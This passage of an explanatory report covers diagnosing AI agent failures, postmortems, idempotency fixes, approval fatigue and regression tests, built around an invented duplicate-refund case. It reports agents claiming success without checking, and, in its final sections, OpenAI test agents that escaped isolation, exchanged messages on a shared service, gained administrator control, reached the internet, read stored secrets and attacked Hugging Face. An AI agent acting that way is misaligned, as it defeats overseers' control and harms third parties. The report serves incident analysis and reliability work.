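Early errors are hard to find even with a full trace. In one of the three systems, GPT-4o found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until a later action fails. A person or model reading the trace then tends to notice the later action.

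Access to the correct result also helps. In the main tests, GPT-4o's input included the right answer to the task or the outcome of the software tests. Without this information, its accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 26%.

### What are failure taxonomies for?

A taxonomy sorts failures into named types. MAST, one of the best known, lists 14 types of failure in systems with several agents, such as poor coordination or a missing check. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST covers more than 1,600 traces and that faults in coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by a single model. TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues, combines a taxonomy with a set of traces for testing automated debugging. The models they tested did badly, according to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*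 (2026).

If several reviewers label failures using the same taxonomy, a company can count each type and see, for example, that missing checks account for a third of its failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to develop their first set of labels from their own traces, which makes sense because a payment agent and a coding agent fail in different ways.

A label doesn't establish a cause, however. MAST's developers found that verification failures were also common in successful runs. If an agent often skips the ledger check without harm, "skipped a check" may accurately label a duplicate refund, but it doesn't explain why this run went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell from a finished trace whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. They want anyone who claims a cause to rerun the agent with only that changed.

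### How can a team test a suspected cause?

An engineer can do this without special attribution software, given a good trace and a safe copy of the tools:

1. **Compare the failure with successful runs.** For the refund agent, the most useful comparisons are runs in which the tool also timed out but the agent checked the ledger. The point where the runs diverge is the first suspect.
2. **Restore the situation just before that point.** The copy needs the same conversation, a ledger that already shows 12 payments, and a simulated payment tool.
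3. **Change one thing,** such as the wording of the tool's reply.
4. **Run both versions many times.** The unchanged version matters as much as the changed one.
5. **Compare the failure rates.**

The fourth step is easy to skip. The refund agent in the earlier example checks the ledger nine times out of ten, so an engineer who changed the error message and reran the agent once would probably see a clean run and credit the new message. The definition of the earliest correctable error assumes that a correction either prevents the failure or doesn't, but for an agent it is more useful to measure how much the correction lowers the failure rate.

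These invented results come from 100 runs of each version:

| What the model receives after the timeout | Runs that resend without checking |
|---|---|
| "Timeout" | 10 |
| "Timeout: 12 of 40 refunds completed" | 1 |
| "Timeout: request sent to payment service" | 9 |
| "Timeout", plus a standing instruction to check the ledger | 2 |

The count of completed refunds seems to help. If the message made no difference, a gap as large as 10 failures against 1 would appear only about 1% of the time. The third version, a control, is about as long as the second but has no useful information. It still had 9 failures, which suggests that a longer message isn't enough by itself. The standing instruction also helps, but the difference between 1 and 2 failures is too small to show which fix is better.

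The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly this many runs:

*n* = 7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 1% takes about 100 runs of each version, and detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430. With 20 runs of each, an original version that fails 10% of the time would show no failures about 12% of the time.

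Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change to what the agent sees. Investigators can repair an error in the history, replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length, insert an error into a clean run, or make the same words appear to come from a different source. In one experiment of the last kind that they cite, researchers presented a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning as a message from a user or tool, or as stored memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The refund team could test whether the agent is more likely to question "the batch failed" when the words appear to come from the tool.

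The edited history must still match the state of the world. If investigators deleted the first batch from the conversation but left its 12 payments in the ledger, they would be testing a situation that could not have arisen in the original run.

A restored copy may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 test situations in which a tool failed at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically to each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when the tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all the differences disappeared.

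The test used no language model, and the final score was the same in every case, so it doesn't show that such differences lead investigators to the wrong cause. But it does show that agreement between copies is a poor check, so teams should compare an unedited copy with the original run before they change anything. No measured rate of agreement between an unedited copy and the original run has been reported for any of the rerun methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed.

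Chen and colleagues automated a short version of the rerun. A model proposes up to three suspect steps, and the software replays the run, alters the input at each one and checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures. The gain is small, perhaps because behaviour can improve for three steps without the task going on to succeed.

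### Is there a single root cause?

Safety scientists have a long-standing objection to this kind of search. In their view, the single root cause of an accident is an artefact of where the investigators stopped looking. The refund case shows how this happens:

- The agent paid customers twice because it resent the whole batch.
- It resent the batch because the model's output treated the timeout as proof that nobody had been paid.
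- The model had nothing better to go on, because the payment tool did not report the 12 completed payments.
- The tool did not report them because the platform team built it for people, who would look at the ledger after an error.
- Nobody revisited that design when agents started using the tool, because no one had the job of doing so.

An investigator could stop at any line and call it the root cause. Someone who can only edit prompts will probably stop at the second, and someone who has to defend the platform team may stop there too. Under both definitions of the decisive step, the search also ends early because the answer has to be a step in the run. The last two lines describe decisions people made months before the run, so even perfectly accurate attribution would not find them.

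Some causes lie outside the agents' actions. *TRACE* (2026) includes a constructed example in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice. Its instruction file still allows the standard payment route below $50,000, but company policy has lowered the limit to $25,000. The agent uses the standard route, and later steps ignore two warnings that the invoice needs review. A reviewer who has to name a step may choose one where a warning was ignored and leave the outdated file in place. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs from a test of tool use and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

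Experts also disagree when they look only at the run. The three experts in the study by In and colleagues worked separately and could mark as many steps as they liked. All three agreed on only 16% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56% were marked by only one expert. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of a good plan, as one expert might think the agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept that it started by writing code. In and colleagues conclude that many failures can reasonably be attributed in several ways.

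They also argue that models only seemed bad at attribution because earlier tests accepted one answer. When they scored models on how well each model's ranked list of steps matched the experts' combined list, all the models did much better than chance. This argument is partly convincing, since people often disagree about which step caused a failure. But a model's list can resemble the experts' list without identifying a step whose correction would prevent the failure, and nobody reran the agents to check.

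Even when several factors combined to cause a failure, as in the refund case, responders still need a place to act. The engineer on duty has to know what to change before the next batch goes out at 9 a.m. A decisive step is a point where a change would have helped, even if other changes would have helped too. The team can also start a rerun from there.

These positions conflict only if a review treats the decisive step as the whole explanation. A review can record step 5 as the earliest correctable error and step 6 as the point where failure became unavoidable, then list the contributing factors separately, including those that predate the run. If the review has a single "root cause" field, people will fill it with whatever they found first.

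### How do benchmark failures differ from real ones?

Researchers often create failures on purpose so that they know which step caused each one. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 such failures. To create them, researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the agent continue. They kept the altered run only if the error made it fail, according to *ReCast* (2026).

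An inserted error can be easier to recognise than a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier to judge each step's reasoning without seeing any other step. It picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, even though most errors can only be recognised in context. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, picked the faulty step in 59% of runs from one of those systems.

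In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models' scores fell by at most 9. The trained models had apparently learned to find where the reasoning stopped.

The ranking of methods can even reverse on natural failures. In another collection, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A company choosing an attribution product should therefore ask for the product's results on natural failures, and preferably test the product on a few past incidents whose causes the company has confirmed by rerunning them.

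Even natural benchmark failures are simpler than many production incidents. The 220 runs from Chen and colleagues use public research questions and software repair tasks, where a failure is usually a wrong answer or a failed test. A real incident may involve irreversible payments, another team's tool, or a misleading note saved by an earlier run. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that *Who&When Pro* starts from a run already known to have failed, so a good score on it is not evidence that the same method would notice a failure as it happens.

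### Can responders rely on automated attribution during an incident?

Companies can use the answer to decide what to read first. In the 2026 results, accuracy at naming the right step ranges from about a quarter to a half, so acting directly on the answer would often mean fixing the wrong thing. Accuracy is higher for naming the right agent, which may be enough to decide which team to call.

The errors can also be persuasive. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that models tend to settle on a plausible failure before examining all the evidence, and that a wrong attribution can lead to unnecessary interventions. A model might blame the refund on slow software because the timeout is the most visible error in the trace. The platform team could then spend the night making the tool faster while the agent could still repeat payments. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex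 Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds language models extremely good at searching logs and traces in live incidents, but weak at telling causation from correlation. His caution is somewhat more credible because his employer makes the model.

Models do better on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested only whether they could tell if a failed software task was the agent's fault or a defect in the task. The best system, which could run code and tests, scored 0.83 for agreement with people, compared with 0.93 between people (1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models too often blamed the task when the agent was at fault. A responder could first ask a model a similar question, such as whether the fault lies in the agent or the payment tool, and have it run a test to support its answer.

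Asking several models also helps. In and colleagues recommend combining models from different companies and allowing some randomness in their answers. On their longer runs, the best mix of three models scored 0.50 for matching the experts' ranking, compared with 0.44 for the best single model and 0.13 for random guessing. Responders can start with the steps that several models name, though the models may all make the same plausible mistake.

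Companies should contain the failure without waiting to find the step that caused it. They can rerun 100 or more trials once the money is safe, and should do so before anyone changes a payment tool that other teams depend on.

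## How does a finding become a fix that holds?

The refund team's reruns suggest that the agent resends far less often when the timeout message includes the number of completed payments. For that finding to protect anyone, someone has to change the software, test the change and make sure that later updates don't undo it. The team assigns this work in the postmortem.

### What goes into an agent postmortem?

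An agent postmortem has the same parts as any other, plus a record of which versions were running and what the agent had permission to do. agent-axiom's *Postmortem Template for Agent Systems* has fields for the trace, the release and its latest change, the approval settings, and the account whose permissions the tools used. If a team can't fill these in quickly, agent-axiom considers that a second problem, this one in the company's records or release process. The template also covers which check should have stopped the action.

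For the refund case, the main entries might be:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | 09:14:06 first batch sent; 09:14:36 timeout after 12 payments; 09:14:39 all 40 resent; 09:14:58 agent reports success |
| Detection | An accountant noticed a customer with two refunds nine days later; no alert went off |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, harness and payment tool, with the date of the last change to each |
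| Permissions | The credential allowed any refund, any number of times, without approval |
| Contributing factors | A bare timeout message; a tool that accepts repeats; output that treated the timeout as proof of no payment |
| Missing check | Nothing compared the agent's report with the ledger |
| Action 1 | Make the payment tool reject repeated refunds (payments engineer, platform team, 15 May) |
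| Action 2 | Add a test in which a batch times out halfway (the agent's developer, 15 May) |
| Action 3 | Compare the ledger with the agent's report after every run (finance systems engineer, 29 May) |

In *Postmortem Action Items*, Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) describe Google's practice of wording each action so that it starts with a verb, has a narrow scope and makes clear when it is finished. "Investigate the payment tool" is too broad and doesn't make clear when the work is finished. They also warn against assigning work to another team without discussing it first. The refund team can't complete Action 1 itself, so a payments engineer should help write the postmortem and agree to the date.

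### Which fix protects the most agents?

The team has four obvious ways to stop the duplicate refunds, and each depends on something different:

| Fix | What it depends on | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to check the ledger | The model following the instruction every time | Agents with that prompt |
| Have the harness check before any resend | The ledger already showing every payment from the first attempt | Agents on that harness |
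| Require a person's approval | The person noticing the repeat | Agents whose requests go to that person |
| Have the payment tool ignore repeats | Each refund keeping the same unique key | Every agent, script and employee that uses the tool |

The last fix relies on an idempotency key, the same kind of unique number that can make a cleanup safe to repeat. If the tool receives the same key again, it returns the stored result of the first payment and pays nothing. In the refund case, the second batch would have carried the same 40 keys as the first, so the tool would have returned stored results for 12 of them and paid only the other 28 refunds.

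In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) compared fixes like these in simulated services for billing, email and other work. Li made requests time out or fail in various ways, then counted duplicates in a ledger that the agents couldn't see. The study covered nine models in 25,930 runs and compared fixes on four of them. Five sentences of advice in the prompt cut the weakest model's duplicates from 40% to 32% of the runs with a fault, but did little for the strongest two. A harness that checked before resending cut the weakest model's rate to 35%, and a version with extra safeguards, such as attaching keys where tools accepted them and blocking repeats it couldn't check, cut it to 23%. Neither version reduced duplicates for the strongest two. When every tool that needed keys accepted them, the rate across all four models fell from 28% to 4%.

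When a batch timed out partway, as in the refund case, either using the harness with extra safeguards or offering keys on every tool cut duplicates from 25% to zero. Checking the ledger doesn't prevent duplicates if the original batch is still running. The ledger shows 12 payments, the agent sends the other 28, and then the original batch resumes and pays those 28 too.

Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out a double payment. Suppose a request times out and the ledger shows no payment. The request has either died or will go through after a delay δ, and until then the agent can't tell which. If the request has died, the agent must resend it to finish the task. Suppose it always does so within time *T*, and that the ledger takes time λ to show a new payment. Then whenever δ > *T* + λ, the agent will also resend a request that is still running, and the customer will be paid twice.

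If the company knows the longest possible delay, agents can avoid duplicates by waiting that long before the check. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of runs. With keys and no added wait, the rate was 8%.

The remaining duplicates came from inconsistent use of the keys. None of the 432 late requests that agents retried with the original key produced a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 retries did. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both led to duplicates. The model therefore shouldn't choose the key, and the tool should reject refunds without one. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a framework that enforces keys for every tool that changes data.

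The key's contents and how long it is kept also matter. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the details of the request and a block of time. This catches a quick retry by the same agent, but it misses a retry in the next block of time or a second agent refunding the same order, because the key would be different. The framework in *Agent-First Tool API* keeps keys for 24 hours by default, which is too short if someone reruns a failed batch two days later. For refunds, a safer key is the number of the approved refund request, which the tool should keep as long as the payment record. If the customer is owed a second refund, it would have a new request number and still go through.

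If 20 agents use the payment tool, the platform team has to change it only once, and agents built later are protected too. Railway's delay on API deletions has the same advantage. A key won't stop a refund to the wrong customer or for the wrong amount, so the ledger comparison is still useful.

Fixes in the harness can also make things worse. Software libraries often retry failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. In another test, the model received a message that the harness would check before resending anything. One strong model asked a person for help less often, and its rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

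### Does it help to have a person approve each action?

A person can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, and may know things that are in no database, such as a promise made to a customer by phone. Li's results offer some support for involving people. When the strongest models had no way to check whether an action had gone through, they usually asked a simulated operator, and they duplicated 13% of those actions, compared with about 30% of the actions they could check themselves. But the operator looked up what had happened and always answered truthfully, whereas real approvers often see only a short prompt and a button.

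People are poor at catching dangerous actions in approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who decided whether to approve a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

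Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems. But the gap is very large, and a duplicate refund would be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also found weak human review. Participants in its experiment wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. Under those rules, 148 actions went beyond what the task required, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

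One reason is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners who keep clicking "approve" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so their clicks are poor evidence that they trust the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a prompt might show the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do to their files.

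Code review has a similar capacity problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

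The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. That is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that many defects and incidents don't lead to a reversal. The study covers one company with unusually generous AI budgets. Even so, a sign-off rule like the one reported at Amazon would be hard to sustain there without more reviewers.

Approval also works badly when the harm comes from a combination of actions, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. In the refund case, both batches contain the same 40 legitimate refunds, so someone who approved the first batch would have little reason to refuse the second. A better approval prompt would warn that 12 of the orders already have refunds, but a harness with enough information to write that warning could remove those orders instead.

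Approval makes more sense for decisions that software can't settle, such as an unusually large goodwill payment. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests, perhaps because a plan gives them a real choice. The number of requests also has to stay small. If 2,000 runs a day move money and each approval takes two minutes, staff would spend 67 hours a day approving them all. If one run in 500 involves a timeout and staff approve only the resends, they would spend about eight minutes a day.

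### How does an incident become a regression test?

A regression test recreates a past failure and runs again after every change to see whether the failure returns. For the refund agent, the team can build one in four steps:

1. Save the request, the order list and the ledger as they were before the run.
2. Replace the payment tool with a simulated one that pays 12 customers and then times out.
3. Define success by the ledger: 40 payments, one for each order.
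4. Run the test many times, and repeat it whenever the model, prompt, harness or tool changes.

The test shouldn't rely on the agent's own report. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced duplicates.

The team also needs a version in which the tool times out before paying anyone, where the agent should send all 40 refunds. This version catches a fix that fits only the original incident, such as always skipping the first 12 orders after a timeout.

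The payment tool is easy to test because it involves no model. An engineer can send the same refund twice, once in sequence and once at the same moment, and confirm that the ledger shows one payment each time. The agent's behaviour varies between runs, so a few clean runs prove little. An agent that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| True failure rate | Passes 20 runs | Passes 60 runs | Passes 300 runs |
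|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | Almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

If an unfixed agent fails 5% of the time, it has a 36% chance of passing a test of 20 runs (0.95²⁰). Rerunning the test until it passes, with up to three attempts in total, raises that chance to 74%.

After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

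*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs. However, a team that requires 300 clean runs will reject an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Li corrects for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 300 runs come from 12 scenarios with 25 runs each, and the correlation is 0.1, they count as about 88 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

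Forcing the timeout in every test run greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If one batch in 500 times out and the agent mishandles 10% of those timeouts, only one ordinary run in 5,000 would fail. That is the same rate as in the monitoring example, so the team would again need about 15,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With a timeout in every run, it would need only 29.

Companies may often fail to add a new test after an AI incident. Wells, in *The Post-Incident Evaluation Playbook for Turning AI Failures Into Reliability Gains*, says that only 51.7% of incidents lead to one. He gives no source for the figure, and his employer, Galileo, sells testing software.

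### Will the fix survive the next release?

After the tests pass, the company can release the fix in stages, starting with a small share of runs. This limits the damage if the fix has introduced a new problem, but a first day without failures is weak evidence that rare faults are absent. With the 20 harmful runs a day from the monitoring example, a 1% release would include a harmful run only about once every five days.

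Changing models can also bring the failure back. For faults that an immediate check could have resolved, Li found duplicates in 0% of runs with GPT-6 Astra and 43% with Microsoft's mai-code-1.1-flash. A company that switches to a faster model to save time could therefore unknowingly lose this protection. Small prompt edits matter too. When Li removed one sentence from the prompt that asked for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates from these faults rose from 12% to 22%. Someone shortening a long prompt might easily delete such a sentence.

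Three commercial harnesses and a minimal one had similar duplicate rates when they ran the same models. Rerunning the tests after a harness update still makes sense, in case the update adds automatic retries.

### What if the fault is in the vendor's model?

A company that rents a model usually can't change how it was trained, so it can't remove the model's tendency to treat a timeout as a failure, follow instructions hidden in a document or report success without checking. Li also found no sign that models take more care with irreversible actions. After an unclear error, they repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

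The company can still reduce the harm. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a partly trusted human delegate, whose authority the company should limit and whose mistakes it should be ready to undo. For the refund agent, this could mean a daily spending limit, a credential that covers only approved refund requests, and an automatic ledger comparison. There is little research on this kind of work. Only two of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed were mainly about operations.

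The software around a model can also change the results, even when the model stays the same. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 6% when OpenAI's automatic review was on. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but this comparison is between two settings of the same OpenAI product.

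The company can also move to a model that passes its tests, or stay on an older version while the vendor still offers it. It should send the vendor the trace and the regression test, since a repeatable failure is easier to investigate than a complaint. But "wait for the vendor to fix the model" is a poor postmortem action because nobody at the company can complete it, so the postmortem should also include a fix the company controls.

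### Do companies finish their postmortem actions?

Little data exists on how many actions companies complete. Lunney and colleagues, drawing on thousands of Google postmortems, call lack of follow-up the most common shortcoming, but don't give a completion rate. They found that Google closed high-priority actions faster on average, but among the actions still open, those with the second-highest priority had been waiting almost as long as those with the lowest. An important action that isn't completed in its first few weeks may be no more likely to get attention than a trivial one.

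*Where does the time go after you resolve an incident?*, from the software company incident.io, analysed 14,000 follow-up actions by the company's customers. The median completion time was seven days, with the fastest quarter taking less than a day and the slowest quarter about three weeks or more. The figures don't show what share of actions were never completed, and companies that pay for incident software may be more diligent than most.

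Deadlines and named owners are the usual remedies. PagerDuty's *Accountability* sets a 15-day limit for high-priority actions after the most severe incidents and a 30-day limit for the next severity level. Lunney and colleagues also recommend closing actions that nobody will ever have time for, because they distract from the rest.

Google reports that after an outage involving its automation for decommissioning machines, engineers spent several weeks adding checks and making the process safe to repeat. It says a similar incident three years later did far less damage. This is a single case that Google chose to publish.

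Some engineers think that tracking actions can interfere with learning. ACM Queue describes meetings that turn to remediation because time is running out or because people want to escape a tense discussion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, the software company Honeycomb stopped tracking actions because its teams would have done most of them anyway. Its reviews now focus on what surprised people. That may suit a company with about 35 engineers who control their own systems. But in the refund case, the main fix belongs to another team, which may never hear about it unless someone records and tracks it.

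### Who is accountable when an agent took the action?

The employee who requested 40 refunds didn't decide to make 52 payments, so a blameless review examines how the request could lead to the extra payments. But someone still has to be responsible for the repair, and it can't be the agent. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, faulting people for something they didn't know would cause a problem is counterproductive, but they should take ownership of fixing it.

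With an agent, that ownership can follow what each person controls. The employee is responsible for whether the 40 refunds were due. The agent's developer is responsible for its prompt, harness and tests, and the platform team for a tool that pays twice. A manager who gave the agent permission to issue refunds is responsible for the limits on it.

An approval step can blur these responsibilities, because the person who clicked "approve" is easy to blame after an incident. In Anthropic's study, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. An approver who does the same is behaving like most people, and disciplining them would leave the next approver with the same prompt. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether a new hire, or a sleepy engineer at 4 a.m., could have made the same mistake. If so, the company should change the system.

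A postmortem is harder to keep blameless when someone knew about the risk. Suppose a manager had heard that the payment tool accepted repeated requests but connected the agent anyway to meet a launch date. The postmortem should include that decision and the deadline as contributing factors, because other managers will face the same pressure. The company should decide outside the review whether the manager acted acceptably, so that people keep reporting weaknesses.

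## Why does a warning seen by one team fail to reach the others?

The refund team's postmortem can protect other teams only if they hear about it. A warning that comes before any damage is even less likely to spread, because companies rarely write a postmortem when nothing has gone wrong yet. The best-documented example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the attack, and each time the work continued or soon restarted.

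### Who knew what, and when?

The agents were first in training runs and later in ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and, in most runs, away from each other. But according to OpenAI's technical report, one agent left a note for others on a shared internal service on May 12, and more agents soon began exchanging messages there. By May 26, some had reached the internet without permission.

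Around that date, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team, whether the team told anyone, or what it did next. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI "knew" about the internet access in late May. One team did, but the people who later had to decide whether to stop the agents may not have known.

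On June 27, a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. On-call responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The responders advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before.

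Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity caused the service to fail. Responders opened a security incident the next day, discovered the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. They saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. On July 6, OpenAI reported the vulnerability to the service's developer, and on July 7 it resumed the evaluations. The people leading the response did not know about the message board and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. The rebuild happened to clear the board, but by July 8 the agents had a new one and were back on the internet.

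The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI didn't notice it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems.

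On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials and said the address of OpenAI's shared service had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

At each point, a fairly simple rule could have connected the responders with people who knew something useful:

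| Date | What the people responding knew | What others knew | A rule that could have connected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Security staff knew which systems the agents could reach from there | Report any breach of isolation to the security on-call, even if it did no harm |
| June 27 | Agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network | A team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier | Search past reports before closing an alert, and treat a repeat as more serious |
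| July 5–7 | Agents had taken control of a shared service | That team and the June 27 responders had seen the messages | Before a restart, ask everyone who has reported a problem with the service |
| July 17 | Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent system | Colleagues had dealt with OpenAI agents breaking out of isolation less than two weeks earlier | After any attack by unidentified agents, check the company's own test runs |

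The separation between teams doesn't easily explain the third row on its own. On-call responders learned about the messages on June 27, but eight days later the leaders of another response to the same service apparently didn't know about them. The knowledge may have been lost between two shifts of the same function, and a search for the service's name might have turned it up.

### How much of this is hindsight?

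People who know how an event turned out tend to see its warning signs as clearer than they were at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely and changed their minds about which earlier details mattered. Anyone reading OpenAI's timeline after the attack also knows the outcome.

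The three signs were mixed in with a lot of other information. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters reporting that evaluations run so fast and produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. The June 27 alert also came from a test that asks agents to hack software, so staff may have thought the scanning was part of the test. OpenAI has not published how many similar signs its staff saw that spring. Letting the run continue was an ordinary decision if dozens had been false alarms, but it is much harder to defend if there had been only two or three.

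Some criticisms don't rely on hindsight. The internet access in late May broke the rules of the runs, so someone could have reported it without predicting an attack on another company. By July 5, responders also knew that agents had taken over a shared service, which was a good reason to watch the restarted evaluations more closely. Jake Williams, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, makes this point in the firm's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) and calls the failure to add monitoring negligence. OpenAI did restrict what agents could do with the service, but the monitors it uses to read agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

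OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI's investigators improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident, which makes a retrospective test easier to pass. A page only alerts people, and the people who responded on June 27 let the run continue.

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ on how much blame it accepts. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

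Outsiders can't yet judge the decisions. METR and Redwood Research reviewed only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI set for them, so their review left out all three earlier signs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes none of the employees' reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI knows why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. Legal proceedings may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

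### What if the warning does arrive?

Better communication would not have helped if the people in charge had already heard the warning and decided not to act. According to New York Times reporting republished in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed.

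An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The newspaper has seen the emails, but it doesn't name the employees, and readers can't see the full exchange. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Even so, the emails concern the lack of monitoring on internal tests, which OpenAI later identified as a factor in the incident.

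The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes similar complaints that employees made to leaders and the board, some before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. According to five unnamed people, some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The complaints were mainly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they are weaker evidence about how the company handled warnings about agents.

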